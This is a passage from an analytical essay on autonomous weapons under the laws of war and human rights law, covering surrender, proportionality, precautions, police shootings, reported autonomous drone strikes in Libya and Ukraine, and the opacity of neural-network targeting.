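Writers separately dispute how well the machine must perform. Sparrow describes three possible standards without choosing between them: the performance of real soldiers, that of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and something close to perfection. Heller compares the machine with tired and frightened soldiers, which is the lowest standard, and a machine could meet it much sooner than the other two.

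Sparrow also considers having troops carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but rebels would probably not have them, and a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender. He thinks it more promising to confine the weapons to settings such as submarine or tank warfare, where surrender is easier to recognise.

### Denial of quarter

The law also forbids denial of quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that using autonomous weapons against people may break this rule if the weapons cannot recognise those who are surrendering or helpless. Whether it does depends on the circumstances, but the risk is greatest with swarms, because their users could expect repeated strikes on people already out of the fight.

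Sparrow thinks much depends on how long the weapon operates alone. A torpedo may take up to forty minutes to reach a ship. If the crew surrenders in that time, their deaths are a tragedy, but the person who fired has done nothing wrong. An underwater drone that hunts ships across a wide area is harder to excuse, because nobody has checked whether a particular crew has surrendered. Whether using such a drone denies quarter depends on whether the rule only forbids armies from refusing surrender on purpose or also requires them to keep surrender possible.

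Wood concedes that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful. Autonomous weapons therefore need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or their users must limit them, for example to single strikes that cannot hit those already wounded. The ICRC doubts that such limits would be enough in realistic combat and wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people.

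### Whether machines already choose people

Anti-personnel mines have long struck people whom nobody selected. Whether newer weapons have done so is much less certain. In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys in Libya. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

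The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, though some news outlets took its account as describing the first killing by an autonomous weapon. It also did not make clear whether the drones had aimed at people or vehicles. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve the attack. Heller counts Libya among the places where armies have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but they may not have switched that mode on. He acknowledges that it is unclear whether Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones have been used in that mode.

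More recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) describes AI that helps drones recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. Following a target that the pilot has picked does not make a drone autonomous, but the software can also find targets. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* quotes someone who says the AI can detect a target a kilometre away when the user may not see it at all. The drone selects the target itself only if nobody has to confirm what the software finds. McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes the war as pushing armies towards that kind of autonomy.

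Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovsky told *New Scientist* that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut, Ukrainian drones flew into a set area, lost contact with their operators, and searched for and attacked targets by themselves (Сизов, 2026, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*). He said that people later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The technology has not come into wide use. The account comes from a developer, and the bodies do not show whether the drones had aimed at the soldiers or at their vehicles.

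Ukraine accuses Russia of doing the same. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that a small Russian drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) adds that the investigators found an Nvidia computer module and still-readable object-recognition code.

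This evidence is better than the evidence from Libya because investigators had the drone itself. It still comes from one side in the war, and object-recognition software can also follow a target a person has picked. If the investigators are right, the drone selected a petrol station, which is a military objective only if it passes the two-part test at that moment. The three people who died were not its target. None of these accounts establishes that a drone selected a human being to attack.

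## Weighing civilian harm and calling off an attack

If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had been a lawful target, the deaths of the three civilians alone would not have made the attack unlawful, because the laws of war accept that attacks on military objectives sometimes kill people nearby. But the proportionality rule forbids attacks that would do too much harm to civilians, and the rules on precautions require attackers to take steps to reduce the harm.

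### What the attacker has to weigh

Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it is likely to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Whether an attack was lawful under this rule therefore depends on what the attacker could foresee at the time, not on how many people it killed.

Expected harm includes indirect harm. The ICRC counts any effect that the attacker could reasonably foresee, however late or far away, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts off its electricity.

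The words "concrete and direct" narrow what counts as an advantage. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about 20 military and legal experts discussed the rule. According to the meeting's background material, the advantage must be substantial and fairly close in time. A British military manual rules out "some pious hope" that the attack might help in the long run. Political gains and damage to civilian morale do not count.

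"Excessive" is the hardest term to apply. According to one of the experts in Quebec, a Dutch lawyer suggested the word at the conference that negotiated the treaty, and the delegates kept it without much discussion. The treaty gives no common unit for comparing lives with military advantage. An attacker can estimate how many people a strike on a radar will kill, but the law doesn't specify how many lives the radar is worth. Its worth also changes, since a radar may matter a great deal on the night before an air raid and hardly at all a week later.

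Military manuals mostly give easy examples. An army may not bombard a village to get rid of one sniper, but it may attack a munitions factory even though some of the workers will die. People disagree about the cases between these extremes. One expert in Quebec described a strike that would kill the leader of the Islamic State group and two junior commanders, along with around 15 civilians, and thought there was no clear answer. In a separate discussion, other experts recalled that different armed forces had given them radically different answers to the same hypothetical scenario.

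Lawyers deal with this by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia suggested this standard. It expected commanders to differ in close cases but to agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) based the test on what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have concluded. One incident in the case was the shelling of a football tournament in Sarajevo, where the crowd of about 200 included many children and a significant number of soldiers. The judges held that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians.

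Under the reasonable commander standard, a court assesses an attack from the point of view of a reasonable commander, but it still has no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. The standard also depends on somebody having made a judgement that the court can examine.

Advanced armed forces already use software to estimate one side of the comparison, civilian casualties, from the type of bomb, the buildings nearby and the time of day. Some also use a grid that ranks harm and advantage as low, medium or high, and classes an attack with high harm and low advantage as excessive. Programmers could put such a grid into a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states see the judgement as a technical problem that can be solved where the surroundings are simple enough, while others think no formula can make it. The experts in Quebec mostly valued these tools as support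 for a commander's decision, not as a replacement for it.

People have no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage either, so the lack of a common unit is not a decisive objection to machines. But a commander can notice that the grid has left something out, for example that the radar no longer matters because the air raid has been cancelled. A weapon can adjust for that only if someone foresaw it or sends it the new information.

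A commander could avoid most of the weighing by setting a very strict limit. During its 2011 campaign in Libya, NATO said it attacked only where it had a "zero expectation" of civilian deaths or injuries, a stricter standard than the law requires. A weapon with a similar limit would not need to weigh the value of destroying a radar against civilian lives. It would still need to detect the civilians, who often take cover behind walls during fighting in towns.

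### The precautions, before the shot and during it

Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions, meaning those practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances. Some can be finished before anyone fires, but others depend on what happens afterwards.

The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. People can fail at this without an autonomous weapon, as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, suggests. When a commander picks out a particular building, she can do most of the checking before she fires. With an autonomous weapon, she can check the target profile and the area beforehand, but only somebody watching at the time could check the particular truck that triggers the weapon.

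She must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. For example, she might use a smaller bomb or attack an office building at night. She makes this choice before the strike, so it doesn't require anyone to watch the strike, but it affects whether anyone can. The ICRC thinks the rule may sometimes require her to choose an autonomous weapon that a person can quickly stop rather than one that nobody can.

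If an attack may affect civilians, the commander must give them an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Someone therefore has to know roughly where and when the shot will come, though nobody has to be watching when it is fired. A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone may not know the place or time. She could warn a whole district to stay away from radars for six hours, but people may not know where the radars are.

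Finally, those in charge must call off or pause an attack, if feasible, once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. More than the other precautions, this one depends on someone watching who can notice these problems. Several experts in Quebec thought that a pilot who arrives to find more civilians than expected must weigh the attack again. One expert at the meeting said that, in his experience, forces had called off more attacks on targets that turned up unexpectedly than they had carried out. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that late checks can prevent many attacks.

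Some states conclude that users must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. Others reply that the treaty requires only what is feasible, and that a duty to supervise would also outlaw "fire-and-forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. One such missile, the heat-seeking Sidewinder, was first used in combat in 1958, according to CNAS (2021), a report from a Washington think tank. Some later munitions release smaller ones, each of which picks its own target from a group that a person has selected.

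The comparison with missiles shows that the law has no general rule against weapons that nobody can recall. It is less helpful for a drone that searches for hours, because a missile usually arrives within minutes, leaving little time for a school bus to pull up beside the target. The ICRC would require designers to let users monitor autonomous weapons and switch them off in time. Where that is impossible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself, with a backup that shuts it down once the weapon has no further military purpose.

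### When the attack begins

Most of these rules apply to "attacks", so it matters when an attack begins. The protocol's definition of an attack doesn't specify this. For a rifle it hardly matters, because the soldier decides, fires and hits within a second or so. But a commander might activate a drone at noon, and it might strike at four. If the attack begins at noon, she is there to assess it, but if it begins when the drone detects a radar at four, there may be no person involved.

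Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide when an attack begins. One is to ask when somebody is first in direct danger, which could be when the weapon selects a target, when it first identifies a possible one, or when it starts comparing everything in the area with its target profile. The other is to look for the human act that sets the attack in motion. The 1996 protocol on mines does something similar by applying the ban on indiscriminate attacks to the placing of a mine. Switching on an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent, except perhaps when the weapon has to travel a long way before it starts searching.

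The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the UN talks, is more cautious. In a passage that Boulanin and colleagues quote, it argues that one firing may be only part of an attack, and that the "mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all". This makes sense for a warship that turns on its anti-missile gun in an empty sea and leaves it on all night, because it would be odd to say that the crew was attacking anyone during that time.

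The ICRC counts every strike as a separate attack and holds that each one begins when the weapon is activated. On this view, a commander who launches a radar-hunting drone at noon has already begun every attack it will make that afternoon. She must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period, and allow for any change she could reasonably foresee.

Part of the ICRC's reasoning is circular. It argues that the attack must begin at activation because people have to make the legal assessments and cannot make them afterward. Anyone who thinks a machine could make some of those assessments will not accept that premise. The comparison with mines is better support, because states agreed to that rule for a weapon that also strikes without further human action.

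The American view that activation is not an attack leaves open the practical question of when a person weighs the civilian harm. The duty to take "constant care" helps a little, since it covers military operations in general and so applies before any attack begins. But it is much vaguer than the duties to verify targets and call off attacks.

### The advantage of the attack as a whole

A related dispute is about how to measure the military advantage that is weighed against civilian harm. When they joined the protocol, several states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared that they would measure the advantage of the attack "as a whole" and not of its separate parts. The standard example comes from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around Calais so that the Germans would expect the invasion there instead of in Normandy. Destroying a bridge near Calais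 had little military value by itself but a lot as part of the deception.

It is hard to say where an attack "as a whole" ends. Some writers would count the military advantage of an entire campaign. The ICRC insists that an attack is a finite event with defined limits, because almost any number of civilian deaths might look small beside the advantage of winning a war.

Autonomous weapons make this more urgent because one activation may lead to many strikes. Suppose a commander releases twelve drones against twelve enemy radars, one of which is beside a clinic. Destroying that radar alone might not justify the expected deaths in the clinic. But if all twelve radars belong to one air-defence network, and destroying them would allow a major air raid, the same deaths might not be excessive.

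The ICRC accepts some pooling of this kind. If the strikes form part of a concerted attack on the network, the commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the drones are searching for whatever radars they can find, she must weigh each strike separately, even though she released the drones together.

The ICRC has also argued, in a paper on war crimes, that an attacker must assess military advantage and civilian harm over the same set of strikes. If the commander counts the advantage of all twelve strikes, she must also count the civilian harm from all twelve. This prevents the most obvious abuse, but it means she needs a rough idea of how many strikes there will be and where, which she may not have.

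### How long a judgement lasts

Even a good assessment of civilian harm can go out of date. Boulanin and colleagues found that states had not taken detailed positions on how far ahead of a strike a commander may make the assessment. Most seemed to think it depends on the surroundings, so an assessment might last for hours in the open sea but minutes on a city street. The chair of the UN expert talks noted in 2020 that human judgement should be "reasonably temporally proximate" to the attack, but did not specify how close.

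Deciding early also has advantages. Several experts in Quebec thought that senior commanders away from the battlefield often make better decisions because they have legal advisers, more information and less stress. But they still can't know who will drive down a road three hours later.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. A commander wants to use an autonomous weapon against a type of military truck. Some civilian trucks also match the target profile, and they enter the area at random, on average once every two hours. She looks at the area, sees no civilian trucks and activates the weapon. If it stays active for *t* hours, the probability that at least one civilian truck enters in that time is

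1 − *e*^(−*t*/2)

This is about 22% for 30 minutes, 63% for two hours and 98% for eight hours. The commander's first look was equally careful in each case, but after eight hours it gives almost no information about who is there.

She could also shrink the area. If only a quarter of the civilian trucks pass through the smaller area, the probability over two hours falls from 63% to 22%. Keeping the larger area and cutting the time to 30 minutes would have the same effect. Doing both would lower the probability to about 6%.

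The ICRC says that activating an autonomous weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A commander who leaves the weapon on for eight hours can hardly say that she did not expect a civilian truck. If she leaves it on for 30 minutes, the answer is less clear, because the law sets no probability at which a risk counts as expected. The ICRC would avoid this problem by allowing these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

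A time limit helps because it gives the commander a reason to look again before each activation. If she sees a civilian truck coming, she can wait until it has gone. The limit does not make the weapon better at telling civilian trucks from military ones. It also gives the weapon less time to find military trucks, so the share of its targets that are civilian may stay the same. If she reactivates it for four half-hours in a row without looking, the overall probability is 63% again.

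This calculation simplifies wartime conditions. A truck that enters the area may leave before the weapon finds it, so these are not probabilities of a strike. Traffic is also rarely random. Families often flee together when fighting starts, so a count from a quiet morning could be badly wrong by the afternoon. The commander can use this calculation only if she knows what will trigger the weapon, which may be hard to know if its software is opaque.

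### When precaution favours the machine

Article 57 may be a reason to use an autonomous weapon if it would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives and achieve the same military result. The duty to choose the least harmful feasible weapon does not in itself favour human control. This is the best reply to the ICRC's argument because both rely on the same rule.

The way soldiers behave under fire gives this reply some support. The experts in Quebec discussed a patrol that is ambushed in a town. The soldiers may be unable to look for civilians without being shot, so they fire towards the source of the shots. Gisel reports that troops in this position typically have neither the information nor the opportunity to weigh civilian harm properly. A machine with no crew could hold its fire and keep looking for civilians.

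Governments have also argued that machines could be more accurate. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a claim that AI "could increase accuracy and precision in the use of force", but also warns of poor design, inadequate testing and users who do not understand their systems. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons reduce the risk of mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

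These claims cover several uses of autonomy. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguishes between helping a weapon hit a target that the operator has chosen, informing the operator's choice, and letting the weapon strike targets that the operator did not know about when she activated it. The case for accuracy is easiest to make for the first use. A bomb that steers itself more precisely onto a chosen bunker may well spare the house next door, but this does not show that a drone will choose the right bunker by itself.

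To show that precaution favours an autonomous weapon, its users would have to compare it with the best feasible alternative, not just with a frightened patrol. That alternative is often the same drone with a person who must confirm each strike. It also has no crew on board, so it could wait just as long before firing. Because better sensors could help either version, the users would need evidence that removing the person reduces civilian harm.

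The evidence would also have to come from conditions like those the weapon would face in use, including bad weather and an enemy who tries to deceive it. And it would have to cover total civilian harm, because a weapon that kills half as many civilians per strike will kill more of them overall if its low cost leads an army to make three times as many strikes.

The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that would otherwise have been feasible. If the weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, it is not enough for its user to say that intervention was impossible. Whether she acted lawfully may depend on whether she could have used a slower weapon, or one that left time for a warning. A timer that shuts the weapon down is useful, but in the ICRC's view it does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

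Under this answer, an army can't make a precaution impossible and then claim that the law no longer requires it. It doesn't follow that the slower weapon is always better, and the ICRC says only that the rules "may" require it. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, the crew could die if a sailor has to approve each shot, and there may be no civilians nearby to protect. When a drone is searching for trucks near a town, there is usually more time for someone to check.

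Jamming makes the second case harder, because the enemy may cut the link a person would have used to check. The army can then say that supervision was not feasible. Whether that is a good excuse depends on what else the army could have done, such as using another weapon or waiting until the link came back.

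## Police shootings and the right to life

Police may shoot someone only for what he is about to do, not for the kind of person he is. A police chief therefore cannot judge hours in advance whom it will be lawful to shoot, since a man who threatens someone's life at four may have been buying groceries at noon. A military commander who launches a drone at noon can make at least a rough judgement about the military radars it may strike at four, because they will still be military radars then.

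The United Nations' Basic Principles of 1990 allow officers to fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient. Officers may fire to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may also fire to arrest someone who poses such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. They may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Before firing, they must identify themselves as police and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to obey it, unless this would endanger someone or be pointless.

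Christof Heyns, the former UN investigator, explained in an April 2014 United Nations report how these rules fit together. Necessity requires officers to start with persuasion and warnings and to use no more force than they have to. Proportionality limits that force, even when more seems necessary. The police must therefore let a fleeing thief go if he threatens nobody and only shooting would stop him. Heyns also wrote that an imminent threat is "a matter of seconds, not hours".

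That is hard to reconcile with switching on a weapon and leaving it to work. Somebody could program a robot to shoot anyone who aims a gun at a crowd, but she would be deciding about a kind of situation, perhaps months before the threat existed. In a second United Nations report that year, Heyns argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the circumstances of each case, including what the person intends. Heller's reply that an autonomous weapon need not read minds is therefore weaker for police weapons. An officer facing a man with a knife has to work out whether he means to attack her or hurt himself, because this affects whether she should shoot or keep talking.

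The Basic Principles also protect officers from punishment if they refuse an order to shoot because it breaks these rules. A robot would carry out such an order unless somebody had programmed it not to. In a 2013 United Nations report, Heyns warned that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorise their own people.

### What the shooter believed

When courts examine a police shooting, they usually start with what the shooter knew and believed. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed a 1988 operation in Gibraltar in which British special forces killed three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group. Superiors had told the four soldiers that the suspects had parked a car bomb and that any of the three could set it off by pressing a hidden button. When the suspects moved their hands suddenly,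 the soldiers shot them. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

The judges accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire to save lives. The shots alone therefore did not violate the right to life. But the court found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated that right in how it ran the operation. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. A soldier who looked briefly at the outside of the car had reported, in effect, that he could not rule out a bomb, but the soldiers who fired were told that there definitely was one. They had also trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. The nine dissenting judges thought that the majority was judging with hindsight.

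If a robot had fired instead, no soldier would have held any belief about what the three people were doing with their hands, so there would have been no honest mistake to excuse. Whoever switched the robot on might have believed that it would fire only at someone about to set off a bomb, but that belief would have been about how the robot would behave, not about what the three people were doing.

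The court's findings about planning are much easier to apply to a machine. Recognition software typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the robot fires. Above that score, the robot fires on a probable match as if it were certain, which is close to what went wrong in Gibraltar. A court could examine who chose the score, what they knew about the error rate, and what they had done to limit the damage if the software was wrong.

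American courts rely on the idea of a reasonable officer. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis policeman had shot an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to flee the scene of a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force on a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. They must also warn him where feasible.

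In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that judges must assess police force from the point of view of a reasonable officer on the scene, whatever the real officer's motives were. The case involved a diabetic man who hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious, and police injured the man during the stop that followed. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the court added that judges must consider the events leading up to a shot as well as the moment of danger.

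A test that ignores motives seems easier to apply to a machine, because a judge could ask whether a reasonable officer with the same sensor readings would have fired. However, *Garner* requires somebody to have had probable cause before the shot, and it is not clear that readings nobody looked at would count. *Graham* also allows for the split-second judgements officers must make in tense and uncertain conditions. It is hard to see why a robot should get the same allowance, since it has no life to lose and could often wait.

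California's supreme court dealt with a crude version of this problem in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). A man who feared burglars had rigged a pistol to fire when someone opened his garage door, and it hit an unarmed 16-year-old in the face. The man argued that he could lawfully have shot the intruder if he had been there. The court refused to judge the device on that basis, reasoning that a person who is present may realise he does not need to shoot, whereas deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion".

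The case concerned a homeowner, not the police, and a robot with good software might well hold its fire if it detected a boy with empty hands. But the court refused to substitute an imaginary shooter for an absent one. The reasonable officer would be the same kind of substitute if no real officer had made a decision.

### Whether a machine would judge badly

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes the fullest human rights case against autonomous weapons. It starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that forbids states to take life arbitrarily. A police killing is arbitrary unless it was necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would have serious difficulty meeting all three conditions, because they would misread tone of voice and facial expressions, could not judge how much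 force a threat warranted, and could not persuade anyone to put down a gun.

Some of its examples are persuasive. A person who meets an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the robot may mistake his fear for aggression. Protesters may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point, and peaceful protesters may be next to violent ones.

Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine without emotions could not predict people's emotions. This does not follow, since a doctor can recognise a disease she has never had. The claim that machines are unlikely to defuse a standoff also looks less certain than it did in 2025, because chatbots can already hold long and persuasive conversations, although this does not show that a hostage-taker would listen to one.

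People also judge badly, as the experiment on anxious police officers showed. Though Heyns criticised autonomous weapons, he conceded in his 2013 report that they would typically not act out of panic, anger or prejudice. A robot could move closer to an unknown person and fire only if the person fired first. It might be able to disarm or immobilise them instead of killing them.

Prejudice can still enter through the software. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. Their error rates for light-skinned men were at most 0.8%, but two of them were wrong about darker-skinned women more than 34% of the time. The programs were not choosing whom to shoot. Developers can also measure such a gap and try to close it, which is harder to do with the prejudices of individual officers. But an unsupervised robot would repeat the same error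 at every encounter until somebody noticed.

The objections show that a machine might judge better than some officers do, but that is not enough to justify removing the officer from the decision to shoot. As with armed drones in war, a remote operator could wait just as long as an autonomous machine, and could keep talking to the person. City police also seldom face jamming or incoming missiles, so they would find it harder than an army to justify a weapon that fires without anyone's approval.

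### Whether any machine should judge

Better software would not answer the argument from dignity. In his 2013 report, Heyns asked readers to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. He thought the question would remain whether it is inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and that if it is, no technical skill could justify using them. Saxon, who bases his case for human reasoning on dignity, also treats dignity and compliance with the law as separate issues. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, he accepts that these weapons may be able to follow the rules on attacks.

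Human Rights Watch argues that dignity depends on how someone reaches the decision to kill. Every person has a worth that others must take into account, and only someone who understands what a life is can do that. A machine instead matches a person to a data pattern that its developers chose earlier, when nobody's life was at stake. Heyns similarly wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality". He believed that a human must make the decision and bear the burden of it. He also pointed out that legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence, because contact between persons matters when the consequences are grave.

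Suppose a city's police officers wrongly kill ten people a year, and robots would wrongly kill four. Anyone who rejects the robots on grounds of dignity alone has to accept six more deaths a year. Heyns addressed this problem in his second 2014 report, writing that human rights thinking does not allow lives to be weighed against one another, because it treats the value of life as unquantifiable. But the six people who would die also have a right to life, and the state has a duty to protect it.

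Critics can also say that human shooters often give their victims no such consideration. The soldiers in Gibraltar hit one suspect with sixteen bullets, in what the court called a "reflex action". A supporter of the dignity argument could answer that the soldiers could at least have considered the man's life, and that others can blame them for failing to. That difference is real, but it may matter more to the people he left behind than to him.

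The dignity argument is stronger for policing than for war, because police already owe a suspect individual attention. They have to warn him, try to persuade him and give him time to obey. However, much of this strength depends on the first argument, that machines are bad at those tasks. If a robot could do them well, only the moral premise would remain, and the 1966 covenant does not state it. Its preamble derives human rights from dignity, but its rule prohibits arbitrary killing.

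The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, has used both kinds of argument. In a comment on the right to life, it wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. This does not rule out a machine that performs well enough. The committee was stricter about protests in 2020, when it wrote that police must "never" use fully autonomous weapons that could apply lethal force to participants.

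Human Rights Watch also relies on the right to a remedy. States must investigate suspicious killings, prosecute serious violations and compensate victims. Under the Basic Principles, the families of the dead must have access to an independent process. Heyns noted in his April 2014 report that failing to investigate a death properly can violate the right to life.

A machine could help investigators by recording everything its sensors detect. Heyns suggested making such recordings compulsory and reviewing the footage after every death. But a recording that shows a man moving his hand towards his pocket cannot explain why anyone thought this was a good enough reason to kill him. At the Gibraltar inquest, which heard 79 witnesses, the soldiers had to explain what they saw and why they fired. Whether a court could convict someone for a robot's shot is a separate problem, because most serious crimes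 require intent or something close to it.

### Armed robots with a person in control

On 7 July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, the police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive and detonated the charge beside him. It was widely reported as the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

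The robot was not autonomous. Officers knew who the man was and what he had done, they had talked to him, and they chose the moment, so courts can apply all their tests to them. It is harder to decide whether the killing was a last resort. The man was dangerous and said that he would kill more officers, but he was also cornered, and nobody had to stand in his line of fire while the robot approached. Officers who are safely out of reach cannot easily claim self-defence, and they may have time to try something else. Explosives also leave no way to wound or arrest a suspect. Heyns had made a similar complaint in 2014, when he wrote that unmanned systems generally do not allow for capture. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes him as saying that armed drones "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people in need.

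On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. The police said they would fit the robots with explosives, not guns, and only a few senior officers could have authorised their use. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later and banned lethal use while a committee looked at the issue again. Many residents did not want police to kill people by robot at all, even with an officer controlling it throughout, so autonomy cannot have been the whole objection.

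Since then, the most serious use of armed drones outside a conventional war has been in Haiti. Since March 2025, a government task force has attacked gangs there with small, remotely piloted drones that carry explosives, killing hundreds of people. One strike in September 2025 killed at least eight children in Cité Soleil, a poor district of the capital. Lawyers disagree about whether the violence amounts to an armed conflict. If it does not, the policing rules apply, and it is hard to see how blowing up a gang leader at a gathering could satisfy them. Florida took a much milder step in 2025, when it funded a trial in schools of drones whose remote pilots can fire pepper rounds at a gunman.

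No police shooting by an autonomous weapon is publicly documented, but some less lethal products come closer to autonomy. Heyns's second 2014 report describes a German system that automatically releases tear gas when an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. The system gives the warning that the Basic Principles require for firearms, but it cannot distinguish a burglar from someone who did not understand the warning.

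## Opaque systems and users who cannot predict them

The German tear-gas system is crude, but its owner can predict what it will do. A commander who activates a weapon that has learned its targets from examples may not know what will set it off, even if she can see the whole area and activates the weapon only thirty seconds before it fires.

### Where opacity comes from

Many programs that recognise objects are neural networks. Engineers show the network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside it until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a missile launcher looks like. If the network mistakes a milk lorry for a launcher, an engineer can inspect every number and still be unable to say why. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque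 "in principle" when not even its developers can understand it. Training the user does not solve this, and neither does disclosure, because the maker has no explanation to disclose. Engineers can sometimes solve it through better design, using explicit rules or a very small model if either works well enough. They could also add software that offers explanations, although Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, warns that these may be wrong and give the operator a false sense of security.

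A system can also be opaque to one person and clear to another. Some guided bombs steer by satellite signals and others follow a laser spot on the target. Engineers understand both methods thoroughly, but an officer who does not know which type she has cannot tell whether a smokescreen will send the bomb off course. A short course would fix this kind of ignorance. The ICRC gives guided bombs as an example of why users must understand their weapons.

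Sometimes the people who could explain a system choose not to. A company might sell an army a program that finds artillery, but refuse to say which images it used to train the program. The army then cannot tell whether those images included guns under snow. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) lists licensing, contracts and the role of private companies among the obstacles to transparency. Disclosure would solve this problem, and a buyer can most easily insist on it before signing. The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026) notes that legal reviews and quality checks take place during procurement. Disclosure will be of limited help if the program is a neural network that the company doesn't understand either.

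A weapon may also stop behaving as it did when its makers tested it. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of civilian systems, points out that two AI systems of the same type may come to behave differently if they keep learning in different surroundings. The same could happen to two drones learning on different fronts.

Learning something new can also make a system lose what it learned earlier. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) describes this problem, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A drone that learns to spot tanks in snow might become worse at recognising ambulances.

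A swarm can surprise its users even if its drones do not learn. Suppose that fifty drones all follow a rule to join any neighbour that reports a target. One false report could lead the whole swarm to attack a bus, although nobody wrote an instruction to attack buses. The remedies are mostly design choices, such as freezing any learning before activation, keeping the swarm small, or making each drone check the target for itself.

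### Understanding, predicting and explaining

Users understand a weapon if they know how it works, including what its sensors measure and what makes it fire. They can predict it if they can say beforehand what it will do in a given place, and explain it if they can say afterwards why it did what it did. The ICRC wants users to be able to do all three, but people can often do one without the others. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly treats predictability and understandability as separate properties.

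Imagine a coastal battery whose neural network distinguishes warships from merchant ships. In two years of trials in one strait, the network has misclassified three of 30,000 sightings. The crew can predict its output very well there, though nobody knows whether it uses the hull, the masts or the wake.

If a weapon fired at anything longer than five metres and hotter than 60°C, anyone could explain any shot it fired. Its makers might have tested it on a snowy plain, where only military vehicles with their engines running were that hot. In a desert town in July, the roof of a parked bus might be that hot too. Nobody could predict what the weapon would hit there until somebody measured what was hot in the town.

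Being able to predict a system matters most before the shot, when a commander has to judge what an attack will do, while explanations are most useful afterwards, to investigators and to engineers trying to prevent a repeat.

### The blind-firing argument

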